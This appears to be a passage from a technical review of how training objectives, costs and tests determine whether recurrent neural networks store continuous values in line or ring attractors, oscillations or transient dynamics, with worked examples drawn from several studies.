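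The copy is slightly too small because, for small b, tanh(bM)/b is about M − b²M³/3. The stored number therefore shrinks a little at every step, and the only true fixed point is 0. A stored 1 falls to one half after about 4.5/b² steps, which is 450 steps at b = 0.1 and 4.5 million at b = 0.001. The three units form an approximate line attractor that drifts more slowly when b is smaller.

The trained reservoir behaved similarly. Its typical error on new data was about 0.003. When run for 500 steps without input, it held values between −1 and 1, while values outside that range moved to the nearer end. Training on only four different numbers was enough for a precision of about 0.001, so the regression filled in the rest of the line. Varying the longest interval between triggers during training from 10 to 1,000 steps made no difference. This makes sense under teacher forcing, because each step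 of a delay is the same copying task, however long the delay is.

When the network received images of digits instead of plain numbers, its output still held the stored digit, but individual units showed no sustained activity because the incoming images kept driving them. When the network had to store three numbers at once, the error rose to about 0.02, and in a few cases one memory degraded faster than the others.

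The line in these networks comes in large part from their design, since the feedback gives the stored number its own channel and the reservoir has no other lasting memory. Ghazizadeh and Ching's networks, which had only two digits to store, did not always form a line even with constant, fed-back outputs.

### Long periods without input

If the loss covers only a short period after the input ends, fading activity can satisfy it. *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (Brownell, 2026) tested this with networks that learn to count. Each network stores the digits 0 to 9 as ten positions of a bump, a localized group of active neurons. It must move the bump from one digit to the next (and from 9 to 0) and keep it there without further input. The neurons lie either on a ring or on a "snake", a line folded back and forth in two dimensions.

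Training began with the digits alone and continued until the readout identified all ten without error. Some networks then trained on counting before training on the individual transitions.

Brownell compared two ways of scoring the transitions. The short version allowed 40 steps for the transition and 10 more afterwards, and averaged the score over the trial. The long version allowed 120 steps and 30 more. It ignored the first 8 steps after the transition began, scored only the late part of the trial and rejected networks that produced the answer as a brief impulse. An automated search used these rules to choose settings such as the strength of inhibition, the leak and the learning rate, so the long version worked partly by selecting suitable networks as well as by training them.

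The accuracies for networks without any additional control mechanism were:

| Layout | Counting practice | Short trials | Long trials, late scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Ring | No | 100% | 100% |
| Snake | Yes | 100% | 88% |
| Snake | No | 94.5% | 84% |

In the short trials, the networks usually got the answer from a burst of activity at the next digit, and this activity decayed once the drive ended. Brownell calls this "impulse cheating" and describes it as the default outcome. Persistent attractor states appeared only under the long rules, and on the ring they lasted to the end of the trial.

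Lengthening the trial was not sufficient by itself, perhaps because of how the scoring works. If the score is an average over the whole trial, a brief burst at the right digit can still outweigh everything else, however long the network then stays nearly silent. Scoring only the late part removes this advantage. However, Brownell gives no separate accuracy for long trials with the old scoring, and the two versions differ in several other ways, so the results do not show how much each rule contributed.

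The snake's errors were concentrated at the step from 9 to 0, which takes the bump from one end of the line to the other. A network that always failed at that step and made no other errors would score 90%, close to the best result of 88%. Local connections can slide a bump along a line but can't make it jump between the ends, a problem a ring avoids because it has no ends. Adding a gate that gave the network more time to settle did not raise the best result above 88%. On the ring, the gate lowered long-trial accuracy to 36.5% for networks without counting practice.

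The study provides limited evidence about how a line attractor forms, because the researcher builds the ring or line into the connections and ten digits need only ten stable states. It also gives only one accuracy for each condition, with no measure of variation between runs. The firmer result is that a network can be highly accurate in a short window and then lose the memory completely soon afterwards.

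### Delays of varying length

Another way to discourage fading or precisely timed memories is to vary the delay from trial to trial. Orhan and Ma trained networks on several memory tasks while varying properties of both the network and the task (*A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations…*, 2019). The networks' activity ranged from nearly persistent to sequential, with different units active at different times. Tasks with more complex temporal structure moved networks towards sequences, and variable delays moved them towards persistent activity. The initial connections also had an effect, so the task alone did not determine the mechanism.

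Qian and Pehlevan's feedforward chain shows why variable delays have this effect. If the chain had 50 units and were tuned for a delay of 10, its output would be 39% of the correct value at time 8 and 34% at time 12. A fixed readout that must work at all three times needs a signal that stays roughly constant from time 8 to time 12.

Orhan and Ma's measure describes activity, which alone does not identify a line attractor. The length of the delay also matters, not just its variability, as in Kurtkaya and colleagues' survey.

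### Reconstructing the past and predicting the future

Some auxiliary objectives require the network to output more than the task needs. Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, trained an LSTM with 128 cells to classify long sequences after reading them. At a random point in each sequence, a second network, starting from the LSTM's current state, had to either reconstruct a stretch of earlier inputs or predict the next ones. The researchers trained first on this auxiliary loss alone, then on its sum with the classification loss.

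They also tested whether the extra loss could replace long-range backpropagation by cutting off the gradients after 300 steps. On small color photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, which the network read one pixel at a time over 1,024 steps, test accuracies were:

| Training | Full backpropagation | At most 300 steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 58.8% | 49.0% |
| With reconstruction | 72.2% | 65.9% |
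| With prediction | 67.6% | 64.7% |

Reconstruction with truncated gradients therefore did better than ordinary training with full gradients. The effect was much larger on handwritten digits, where the last 300 pixels are mostly blank. An LSTM with truncated gradients and no extra loss reached 11.3% accuracy, about chance for ten digits, and adding reconstruction raised this to 96.4%.

In the most informative test, the LSTM was trained only to reconstruct stretches of its past input. A classifier trained on its final state still reached 37.7% accuracy on CIFAR10, against 10% for guessing. Reconstruction alone therefore made the state retain information useful for classification. In a separate comparison, choosing the stretches from anywhere in the past, instead of only the immediate past, improved accuracy by almost two percentage points.

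Trinh and colleagues did not examine the fixed points of these networks. They measured accuracy, training speed and the contribution of each part of the method, and these measurements cannot distinguish a line attractor from transient memory. A single line attractor is also an unlikely solution, because it stores one number and the network had to reconstruct hundreds of pixels.

*Time Makes Space* (2024) examines the attractors of a recurrent autoencoder trained to reconstruct sensory experiences from different locations. The researchers held the input for one location constant, let the state settle, and repeated this for other locations. The settled states changed smoothly with location, as they would along a continuous attractor, but they did so because the inputs changed smoothly. The proof that the network settles shows that, under a constant input, each update brings any two states closer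 together. The network therefore has exactly one fixed point for each input, whereas a line attractor has many fixed points under the same input.

Prediction objectives have come closer to producing a continuous attractor. *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* compares networks that learn to predict sensory input during navigation. Units tuned to particular places emerged under every form of prediction, but a continuous attractor was favored only when the networks had recurrent connections, received head direction as input and predicted several steps ahead. Place-tuned units are therefore poor evidence of an attractor. Predicting several steps ahead may have helped because the network has to keep track of its position before new observations arrive, much as it would during a long period without input.

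Theory suggests how such training could shape a line attractor. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) summarizes an analysis of networks that learn to track a variable such as position from imperfect signals. When the input stops and only noise remains, the networks' activity wanders through states like those of normal operation. It moves in random steps while drifting along the score, the direction in which a state's log probability during normal operation rises fastest.

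Suppose that normal activity lies close to a line and visits every part of it equally often. Away from the line the score points back to it, and along the line the score is zero, so the drift has the form of a line attractor. If activity visits the middle more often than the ends, the score along the line points to the middle and stored values drift there. The distribution of the training data would then help determine how much stored values drift along the line, even though the loss contains no term for this drift.

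### What a loss on the final answer leaves open

Even when a network has resting states, scoring it at the end of the delay does little to constrain how activity reaches them. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, studied networks that had to retain one of six cues. They represented each cue by the activity at the start of the delay and optimized that activity, within limits on its size, so that a decoder could best identify the cue at the end.

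In networks with symmetric connections, the best starting activity resembled the resting state that followed. Without the symmetry constraint, the best starting activity was nearly at right angles to the resting state, and activity changed substantially before settling. Forcing the unconstrained networks to start in the directions of their resting states made the cue harder to decode at the end.

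A linear network of two units shows why:

dx₁/dt = 3x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Every state with x₂ = 0 is a fixed point, so the x₁ axis is a line attractor. Starting activity of size 1 along the line stays at x₁ = 1. Starting activity of size 1 on unit 2, at right angles to the line, decays but drives unit 1 up to 3. Starting activity of size 1 along (1, 3), the selection vector from the first section, produces the largest final x₁, about 3.2. In a symmetric network the selection vector points along the line, so there is no such gain.

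The input on unit 2 takes about three time units to bring x₁ to 95% of its final value. A loss at the end of a long delay does not penalize this early error, but a loss at every moment would, so it could lead to different input weights and different early activity on the same line attractor.

Stroud and colleagues' networks formed separate attractor states when trained with six cues, and the researchers had to encourage a ring attractor explicitly to study one. The loss on the final answer therefore did not determine the shape of the memory or how the network's activity reached it.

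## Experiments that produce memory without a line attractor

Networks trained to hold a continuous value have mostly formed a line attractor or something close to one, whatever their architecture. The line may come from the training more than from the task, because researchers trained most of these networks by gradient descent with a small penalty on the weights, a combination that linear theory links to slow, persistent activity. Ordinary training can also produce other solutions, as in Ichikawa and Kaneko's network, which stored a frequency in the amplitude of an oscillation. Stronger evidence that the tasks don't require a line or ring attractor would come from networks that perform about as well without one on the same tasks that usually produce them.

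### Penalizing resemblance to the standard solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, build such networks on purpose. Their method, Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation, starts from a reference network that they train in the ordinary way. A second network, alt-1, then learns the same task with an extra loss term, which is large when a linear map can reconstruct the reference network's activity from alt-1's activity. A third network, alt-2, has to differ from both. The term is

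penalty = λ [1 − min |R₂M − R₁|² / |R₁|²]

R₁ contains the reference network's activity and R₂ contains the new network's, with one row for each time step of each trial in the batch. The minimum is over all matrices M. The bracket is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the new network's activity does not help the reconstruction.

Both networks must produce the same output, so the part of their activity that drives the output has to match. Qian and Pehlevan therefore remove that part from R₁ and R₂ before computing the penalty. The penalty then measures how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's, because predicting in the other direction can miss a copied solution. Suppose the new network copied the reference solution in two dimensions and filled its other dimensions with strong, irrelevant activity. In a batch of 32 trials with 100 steps each, the reference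 network would explain only about 2/3,200 of the new network's activity, so a penalty in that direction would be almost zero even though the old line attractor was still there. Predicting the reference from the new network detects the copy, because the copy reconstructs the reference perfectly. Two popular measures of similarity between networks can miss a copied solution in the same way.

All the networks had 128 tanh units, and the loss compared output and target at every time step. For each task, Qian and Pehlevan also trained 40 ordinary networks, ten at each of four initial weight scales.

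### Lines and rings that disappear

The first task was context-dependent integration, in which the network had to output the running total at every step. All 40 ordinary networks formed two lines of slow points, one for each context, as Mante and colleagues' network had. In alt-1 the activity oscillated instead. The search still found fixed points, but they were unstable, with complex eigenvalues that made nearby activity spiral away, and the network did not store the total at them. The two contexts produced trajectories of different shapes instead of occupying different regions of state space, as they did in the ordinary networks.

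The second task was to remember the states of three on-off signals. Ordinary networks solve it with eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. Alt-1 had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. Alt-2 had a fixed point at each corner, but these did not attract nearby activity. Both networks made small but visible errors in their output.

In the third task, MemoryPro, the network receives an angle, holds it through a delay of variable length and reports it when a fixation cue disappears. Ordinary networks store the angle on a ring of slow points. Position on the ring doesn't affect the output during the delay, but the ring rotates towards the readout when the cue disappears. Such a ring is only approximately a ring attractor. In one MemoryPro network, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found that the ring consisted of two fixed points and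 the trajectories connecting them, so almost every stored angle would eventually drift to the same value.

In alt-1, a line of unstable fixed points replaced the ring. Trajectories for different angles turned through state space together, and neighboring angles remained neighbors. The direction that best encoded the angle turned with them, so a decoder fitted at one moment of the delay would fail at another.

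There is good evidence that the ring disappeared. Qian and Pehlevan accepted slow points with q between 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, a range loose enough to catch a ring that drifts. After they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, alt-1 and alt-2 predicted almost none of the activity of any ordinary MemoryPro network, which rules out a hidden copy of the ring. The experiment can't show how often such solutions would arise without the penalty, though none of the 40 ordinary networks developed one on the integration task.

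### More noise and longer trials

Qian and Pehlevan then tested all the networks under conditions that training had rarely or never included. On the integration and on-off tasks, they increased the input noise and lengthened the trials. On MemoryPro, they increased the noise and changed the memory load, which is the delay's share of the combined stimulus and delay time. At high load, the angle is shown briefly and the delay is long.

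Under the training conditions, the ordinary networks usually performed best. Under heavy noise, alt-2 did moderately better than all of them on integration, and it still worked when the trials were lengthened. It also had a moderate advantage on the on-off task when noise was high. On MemoryPro, alt-1 did clearly better than the ordinary networks when noise and load were both high, but clearly worse when load was low. Alt-2 never did better than the ordinary networks on this task and seems to have learned it less well.

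Which network is most robust depends on the task. Each comparison sets one alt-1 and one alt-2 network against a population of 40, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the mechanism or from chance in one training run. The results do show that the new networks behave differently from the old ones, and that a line or ring attractor is not always the best choice when trials get hard.

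A small calculation suggests one reason why a turning memory might resist input noise. Let two units rotate:

dx₁/dt = −ω x₂
dx₂/dt = ω x₁

A number z, stored as (z, 0), becomes (z cos ωt, z sin ωt) after time t. Suppose noise enters only through unit 1, which also loaded the number. Noise that arrives while the memory points along x₁ adds to the stored value. Noise that arrives a quarter of a turn later is perpendicular to the memory and leaves its length almost unchanged. Averaged over full turns, only half of the noise variance falls along the memory's direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per time unit, the typical error after 100 time units is 0.07, compared with 0.1 for a single unit that would hold its value perfectly without noise. Qian and Pehlevan did not test this explanation.

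These two rotating units need the same fine-tuning as a line attractor. Their eigenvalues are ±iω, with a real part of exactly zero, and a leak of 1% shrinks the circle just as it shrinks a value on a line. The decoder also has to know how far the state has turned.

### When a moving memory has the better signal

The advantage can be larger if every unit receives noise and only the signal-to-noise ratio matters. Suppose white noise with variance 1 per unit time has been disturbing each unit since long before a pulse of size 1 arrives. Let the score be the squared signal remaining after a delay t, divided by the noise variance, for the best linear readout. For a single direction that decays at rate a, the signal is e^(−at) and the noise variance is 1/(2a), so the score is 2a e^(−2at). It is highest at a = 1/(2t), where it equals 0.37/t. A perfect line attractor has a score of zero because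 its accumulated noise variance grows without limit.

Two units can do better:

dx₁/dt = −a x₁ − (ω/K) x₂
dx₂/dt = −a x₂ + K ω x₁

Here unit 1 receives the pulse and drives unit 2 strongly, since K is large, and unit 2 sends weak inhibition back. If ω is close to zero, the feedback hardly matters and the pair is a two-step feedforward chain. With a larger ω the activity rotates. The best scores for each design, with the connections as strong as necessary, are:

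| Network | Best score, as a multiple of 1/t |
|---|---|
| One leaky direction | 0.37 |
| Two units, one driving the other | 0.77 |
| Two units with rotation | 1.02 |
| Chain of 50 units, read from the last | 4.0 |

The rotating pair does best when it turns by about 110 degrees during the delay. All the designs that beat the single direction amplify the signal early, so that noise arriving later matters less. The drawback is higher activity. The second unit is roughly K times as active as the first, and in a chain, activity grows by this factor at every link.

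The setup also puts the line attractor at a disadvantage. If the noise starts only when the pulse arrives, a perfect line attractor scores 1/t, so most of its deficit comes from noise it stored before the pulse. A brain can't switch off its noise before a stimulus, but a network can sometimes reset its memory between trials, and then the line attractor does much better. Qian and Pehlevan link their oscillating networks to a theory in which efficient, noise-robust memory requires rotations in many dimensions, and to signs of such rotations in recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex.

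### Making activity expensive

Rotation appeared above because a penalty ruled out the usual answer. In the 2026 study that supplied the linear theory, Qian and Pehlevan got rid of resting states in nonlinear networks with a cost that a brain might really face, the cost of being active. They trained 80 tanh units to remember a pulse of +1 or −1 and to output its sign during a window after the delay. The output was free before the window. The loss was

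1,000 × output error + (activity + κ × weights) / (1 + κ)

where activity means the squared firing rates summed over the trial and weights means the summed squares of the recurrent and input weights. A large κ makes weights expensive, and a small κ makes activity expensive.

At large κ, each sign had its own stable fixed point. Below a critical value of κ, these fixed points vanished, and the networks stayed quiet for most of the delay before producing a burst along the readout direction, timed to the window. As κ fell, the number of independent directions in the recurrent weights rose roughly as a power law, much as in the linear networks.

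When Qian and Pehlevan injected noise into the units, networks with less activity had larger output errors. They also computed how strongly a small disturbance at each moment would change the output, and this sensitivity was roughly inversely proportional to the activity cost. The trade-off in the linear bound E_x E_q ≥ τ² therefore also holds, at least roughly, in these networks.

The stimulus had only two values, so a pair of point attractors disappeared rather than a line attractor. The experiment supports the broader claim that whether a network uses resting states depends on costs. That a continuous value would behave the same way as κ falls is still an extrapolation from the linear theory, in which a chain does replace the line attractor.

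### Recordings from mouse motor cortex

The same study tests which balance of costs makes a network resemble a real circuit. In the experiment it models, a mouse receives a cue that means left or right, waits 1.2 seconds and responds after a go signal. The recordings come from the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements. Earlier work on this area had found that directions of activity accounting for little of the variance nonetheless have a large influence on what the mouse does.

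Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 128 units with positive firing rates so that one weighted sum of the rates followed the choice signal in the recordings, the activity that separates left trials from right ones. They fit each trial only until 0.1 seconds after the go signal, then compared the networks with the recordings over the next half second. They trained 20 networks for each combination of seven values of κ, from 0.1 to 100, and three levels of internal noise, including none.

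Predictions for the response period were poor at both extremes of κ. A heavy penalty on activity made the choice signal decay too fast, while a heavy penalty on weights made it saturate and not decay. Intermediate values gave the closest match and also reproduced the odd influence of low-variance directions. When Qian and Pehlevan pushed the state during the delay along directions unrelated to the cue, the choice or the response, the choice flipped more often as the penalty on activity increased.

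On some test trials, the go signal came 1.2 seconds late or never came. Only networks trained with noise kept a stable choice signal beyond the usual delay, as the mice's neurons did in the corresponding trials. The linear theory, in which a penalty on noise sensitivity restores steady activity, may explain why.

The match up to the go signal is expected, since the networks learned it from the recordings. The response period and the pushes are better tests, but they select one region of a grid with only two adjustable loss terms. They show that a mixture of persistence and transient amplification can account for this area, but they don't exclude mixtures outside the grid.

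### Reward instead of correct answers

Researchers can also change the learning signal. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 250 rectifier units on a version of Mante and colleagues' decision task and on a simpler task without context. Some networks learned by supervision, in which they were given the correct output at every step. Others learned by proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method in which the network tries actions and is rewarded for good ones. Training stopped when a network reached 95% accuracy.

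To see what each network had learned, Kononov and colleagues held the stimulus on far longer than usual and let the activity settle. The activity comes to rest if all the eigenvalues for the active units are smaller than 1 in absolute value. If a complex pair exceeds 1 in absolute value, the activity spirals outwards until units switch on or off, and it ends in a quasi-periodic attractor, a lasting but irregular rhythm.

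Supervised networks almost always came to rest, while networks trained by reward often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak. A wider spread of initial weights made oscillation more common in the reward-trained networks but had little effect on the supervised ones. Even the reward-trained networks held their final decision in two stable fixed points, and their oscillations occurred while they were taking in the evidence.

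The result is limited evidence about memory because the rhythms were measured under a constant stimulus, where the network doesn't need to remember anything. The two groups also differed in loss function and training algorithm, not just in the presence of a reward, and there was only one algorithm of each kind. Kononov and colleagues argue that the oscillations help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, because they appear as performance improves. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and propose interventions that would suppress the oscillations directly. Until someone runs those, the finding is that the choice of learning rule changes how often a network oscillates, for reasons that are still unknown.

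### Memory in the phase of an oscillation

For a continuous value, the most complete alternative to a line is the phase of a limit cycle, the position that the state has reached on its loop. Park and colleagues show that it can carry both a memory and a learning signal. Let φ(t) be the trajectory around the loop, so that dφ/dt = F(φ). Differentiating once more gives

d(dφ/dt)/dt = J(φ) dφ/dt

with J the Jacobian at the current state. This is the equation that any small displacement obeys, so the velocity is itself a valid displacement. It grows and shrinks as the state goes round but returns to its old size after every turn. A small push forwards along the loop therefore lasts indefinitely, and in the reverse direction the error signal of backpropagation neither vanishes nor explodes. A network of n units can contain up to n/2 independent cycles, each with one such direction.

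Unlike a ring attractor, a limit cycle persists after a small change in the weights, though its shape and period change slightly. Park and colleagues conjecture that cycles and combinations of cycles are the only dynamics that both keep learning signals from vanishing and generally persist after small weight changes.

The experiments tested this idea by initializing the recurrent weights of tanh networks and GRUs so that the units formed oscillating pairs with different frequencies. Training could then change every weight. On two hard benchmarks, copying a sequence after a delay and classifying photographs pixel by pixel, only the networks initialized this way learned reliably, while plain networks, LSTMs and three designs built for long memory did not. On two other benchmarks, the oscillating initialization led to faster learning and better final results.

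But the trained networks often no longer oscillated. In those networks, the cycles carried the gradient during learning and some other mechanism then replaced them, so these experiments are better evidence that oscillation helps a network learn a memory than that oscillation stores it. Because phase is circular, a learning signal that has traveled far enough around the cycle can also point the wrong way, and Park and colleagues predict that learning would make performance worse at certain delays.

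A stored value is harder to read from a phase than from a position on a line. The value is the phase shift that the input caused, so recovering it requires comparing the phase at the end of the delay with what it would have been without the input. A second oscillator with the same period can provide that reference. If the input advances one oscillator by a quarter of a turn, the lead lasts as long as the periods match. If the periods are 10 and 10.1 time units, the lead changes by about 1% of a turn per cycle, and after 25 cycles the memory is off by about 90 degrees. The single cycle avoided fine-tuning, but the two-oscillator memory needs it to match the periods.

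Park and colleagues respond that biology may fix the periods by other means. They sketch a model of the fly's sense of direction in which each oscillator is a pair of neurons on opposite sides of the brain, and the time a signal takes to cross sets its period. Each turning direction advances a different oscillator, and the phase difference between the two gives the heading. Delay lines convert that difference into a position on a ring where signals coincide. Averaged over a cycle, the activity forms a steady bump that looks just like a ring attractor, so the two would be indistinguishable in recordings slow enough to blur the cycles.

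### What the alternatives cost

Defenders of the line attractor can reply that every one of these solutions has some disadvantage. The best documented is larger weights. In the linear recall task, a line attractor needs a total squared weight of 2, while a feedforward chain of 50 units tuned for a delay of 10, with links twice as strong as the decay, needs about 5,700. Qian and Pehlevan measured weight, activity and noise sensitivity together in their linear networks, so the comparison is complete for those networks. In their nonlinear networks, they also measured output error under injected noise.

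For the networks trained by similarity deflation, Qian and Pehlevan report output errors under input noise and altered timing, and the number of dimensions that the activity fills, but they do not compare the size of the weights or add noise to the units themselves. They also tested how easily task variables could be decoded from the activity. In an ordinary network trained on the integration task, a linear decoder could tell which context was active. Alt-1 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach similar accuracy, and alt-2 needed one to a lesser extent. The strength of the irrelevant stimulus, which ordinary networks encode steadily, was often impossible to recover from alt-1 with a linear decoder.

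Activity in ordinary networks resembles recordings from animals on similar tasks in this respect, which is evidence against the alternatives as models of the brain. Qian and Pehlevan agree, and suggest that a network could use some of its units for each solution, which would make it more robust while keeping its code easy to read.

The benefits of reward and of phase have not been measured on a common scale. Kononov and colleagues measured accuracy and the type of attractor, while Park and colleagues measured loss and accuracy on benchmarks. A direct comparison would require training a line attractor, a rotating code and a pair of oscillators to remember the same angle, changing their weights by the same small amount, and measuring how fast each one loses the angle.

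## Tests with longer delays, more noise and new inputs

A network that answers correctly after the delay it was trained on may have a ring attractor, a drift too slow to cause errors within that delay, or a chain of units timed to that delay. Researchers can tell these apart by testing the trained network with longer delays, added noise, or input values, such as speeds, that training did not include.

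All three are called tests of generalization, but a line attractor implies a different result for each. Without noise, a perfect line attractor holds its value over any delay. With noise, it slowly loses accuracy because it accumulates noise along the line. With new inputs, it preserves whatever amount the network adds to the total, even if that amount is wrong.

### Finding the ring in a trained network

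Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to remember an angle in two tasks. In the integration task, the network starts at a known angle. At each of 256 steps, it receives an angular velocity and must output the sine and cosine of its current angle. In the memory-guided saccade task (a saccade is a quick eye movement), the network is shown a target on a circle, waits 50 to 400 steps and reports the target's angle after a go cue. Each saccade trial lasts 512 steps.

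The researchers trained plain networks with three activation functions, LSTMs and GRUs, with ten networks in each setting. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units, except the LSTMs, which had half as many to match the number of parameters. The loss was the squared output error, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbed every unit at every step. The analysis of memory errors covers only networks whose squared error was at most 1% of the target signal's power, which corresponds to a typical angular error of about 6 degrees.

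The fixed-point search of Sussillo and Barak returns separate points. To find a connected ring, Ságodi and colleagues proceeded differently:

1. Run 1,024 noise-free trials and let each network continue for 16 times the length of the task.
2. Keep the parts of each trajectory where the state moves at less than a thousandth of its top speed.
3. For each angle on the target circle, take the slow state whose output comes closest, and fit a smooth closed curve through these states.
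4. At 1,024 points on the curve, check whether the decoded angle is rising or falling. Where the directions on both sides point inwards there is a stable fixed point, and where they point outwards there is a saddle.
5. Compute the eigenvalues along the curve. If one is near zero and the rest are clearly negative, activity returns to the ring much faster than it moves along it.

All the solutions contained a slow ring, which noise during training favors. On most rings, stable fixed points alternated with saddles, and their number varied widely between networks. In a rarer solution to the saccade task, the activity never came to rest. Each remembered angle had its own small limit cycle, and the cycles lay side by side around a ring. The output depended on which cycle the state was on, not on its position within the cycle.

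The extraction method can wrongly identify a slow stretch of an ordinary trajectory as a ring if the two time scales are too close together. It failed on some networks that had not learned the task.

### Before and after step 256

On the integration task, the average error at step 256 stayed below the drift bound, which is time multiplied by drift speed. Because the bound is a theorem, this result mainly confirms that the extracted rings were the ones the networks used.

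At later times the error depended on the fixed points instead, as the theory predicts. Ságodi and colleagues found that the long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. A limit cycle has no fixed points, and its largest error is always 180 degrees.

They plot the errors of two trained networks that did about equally well at 256 steps but had different numbers of fixed points. Afterwards the two errors diverged widely. A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose every stored angle moves at 0.01 degrees per step, either towards the nearest of several evenly spaced stable points or steadily round the ring. The average errors are:

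| Ring | 256 steps | 2,560 steps | 18,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 stable points | 2.4° | 11° | 11° |
| 2 stable points | 2.5° | 22° | 45° |
| Limit cycle | 2.6° | 26° | 180° |

A test at step 256 would barely distinguish these networks. The limit cycle's error falls again after step 18,000 as the angle drifts back toward its starting value, but over a long time it averages 90 degrees, the same as random guessing.

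The number of stable points does not fully describe how much information about the original angle survives, because the points may attract unequal shares of the ring. Ságodi and colleagues therefore also measured how much information the final resting state carries about that angle. Two stable points preserve one bit if each attracts half the ring, but only 0.47 bits if one attracts 90% of it. This measure also predicted the average error. LSTMs, GRUs and networks that tracked two angles at once showed the same pattern.

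These long-run results describe networks without noise, which could make the state hop between closely spaced stable points.

A short test can also hide a network's inability to store angles for long. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) examines 36 networks whose connections are based on wiring diagrams of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Their error after 40 steps was only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, and in 31 of them activity returned to a ring of states more than five times as fast as it drifted along the ring. The slowest eigenvalue, the factor by which each update multiplies a small displacement along the ring, ranged from 0.991 to 1.044. At 0.991 a small difference between two stored angles halves in about 77 updates, and at 1.044 it doubles in about 16, so neither kind of network can keep all its angles apart for long. A uniform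 change to the weights also moves the eigenvalue away from 1, so the researchers describe these attractors as knife-edge.

### Networks with the same outputs

The networks in these comparisons started from different random weights, so they could differ in many ways. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer comparison, in which one trained network gradually changes into another while its outputs stay nearly the same.

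The loss is the squared difference between the outputs of the changing network and those of the original. This loss is zero at the original weights, where the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives, shows which weight changes affect the outputs. Most directions have almost no effect. The method takes a small step along these directions, corrects any change in the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent, and recomputes the Hessian when the loss rises above a threshold. The researchers can choose the steps at random or so that they move the network towards a particular property.

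The initial networks had 64 tanh units and remembered three on-off signals at eight stable fixed points. In a random walk, a connected region with eight distinct parts, one for each memory, replaced the fixed points. The state kept moving within its part, mostly in directions that did not affect the output.

Steered walks went further. One moved towards activity with a different geometry and ended at a network that recovered less well after a push to its state. Another moved towards different recurrent dynamics and ended at a network that gradually lost its memory over longer delays. All the networks still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. These results show that networks connected by a path of nearly perfect performance can behave differently at long delays, so a low training loss does not determine how long the memory lasts. The memories here were discrete, so the results are not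 evidence about line attractors in particular.

### A flatter ring

If drift limits the memory, a flatter ring should help. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* tests a network design with this aim. It has an excitatory population R, which stores the memory, and an inhibitory population G, which divides the excitatory input:

τ_R dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I) / (η + G)
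τ_G dG/dt = −G + W f(R)

J and W are matrices of positive weights, f is the activation function, I is the external input, and η is a positive constant for each unit. The division works unit by unit.

The division regulates how strong the activity is. For example, with one unit of each kind, J = 2, W = 1, η = 1 and f(R) = R, both units rest at 1 because 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If both rise to 1.5, the drive on R is 3/2.5 = 1.2, so R falls. If both drop to 0.5, the drive is 1/1.5 = 0.67, so R rises. This restoring effect need not act on the pattern of activity across units, which carries the angle.

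The researchers used versions of the same two tasks, with GRUs and LSTMs as baselines, and ran five networks per setting. On the saccade task, the output of the new networks drifted by at most about 0.001 to 0.0001 per step. On a circle of radius 1, the error over a 400-step delay could therefore reach 23 degrees at the faster speed and 2.3 degrees at the slower one. They measured the drift from states at the end of the trial, when the network was reporting the angle. The output has to be zero during the delay, so the ring that holds the angle during that period may drift at a different speed.

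Most fixed points in the saccade task were "marginal", which in this study means their largest eigenvalue was within 0.001 of 1. If that eigenvalue is 0.999, the stored memory can still fade over delays a few times longer than those in training.

The GRUs and LSTMs did not learn the saccade task, which tests pure memory, at any learning rate the researchers tried, though they say special tricks might have helped. The flat rings therefore can't be compared with gated networks on that task. The gated networks did learn the integration task, and their rings broke up into alternating stable points and saddles.

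A better control subtracts G from the input instead of dividing. This network also formed marginal fixed points on the saccade task. On the integration task, its ring broke up into many stable points, but its test error was about the same as the dividing network's or slightly lower. Within the trained length, a flatter ring did not improve accuracy.

The networks then ran for up to 2,048 steps, eight times the training length of the integration task and four times that of the saccade task. On the integration task, the error of the flat rings kept growing, while the error of the subtractive and gated networks levelled off. On the saccade task, the dividing and subtractive networks got worse at almost the same rate.

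Noise can make the flatter ring less accurate. Suppose that noise moves a stored angle by 0.25 degrees per step in a random direction. On a perfectly flat ring, the typical error is 4 degrees after 256 steps and 11 degrees after 2,048. Suppose another ring has stable points every 20 degrees that hold the state firmly enough to resist this noise. Each stored angle moves to the nearest stable point, and once it settles, the average error stays at 5 degrees. The flat ring is more accurate for about 400 steps and less accurate after that. For very long delays, the best training result may therefore be a ring with many firm stable points, which is further from a continuous attractor than the flat ring.

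Sharpness-aware minimization, which penalizes solutions whose loss rises quickly when the weights change a little, seems to produce many stable points. Lai (2025) used it in *Nonlinear Manifolds Underlie Robust Representations of Continuous Variables in Recurrent Networks*. The networks that best withstood weight changes had many separate fixed points on a strongly folded ring. Networks trained with an extra term that favored a simple, low-dimensional ring withstood them less well. The study compared training objectives on the same test, but that test changed only the weights and not the delay.

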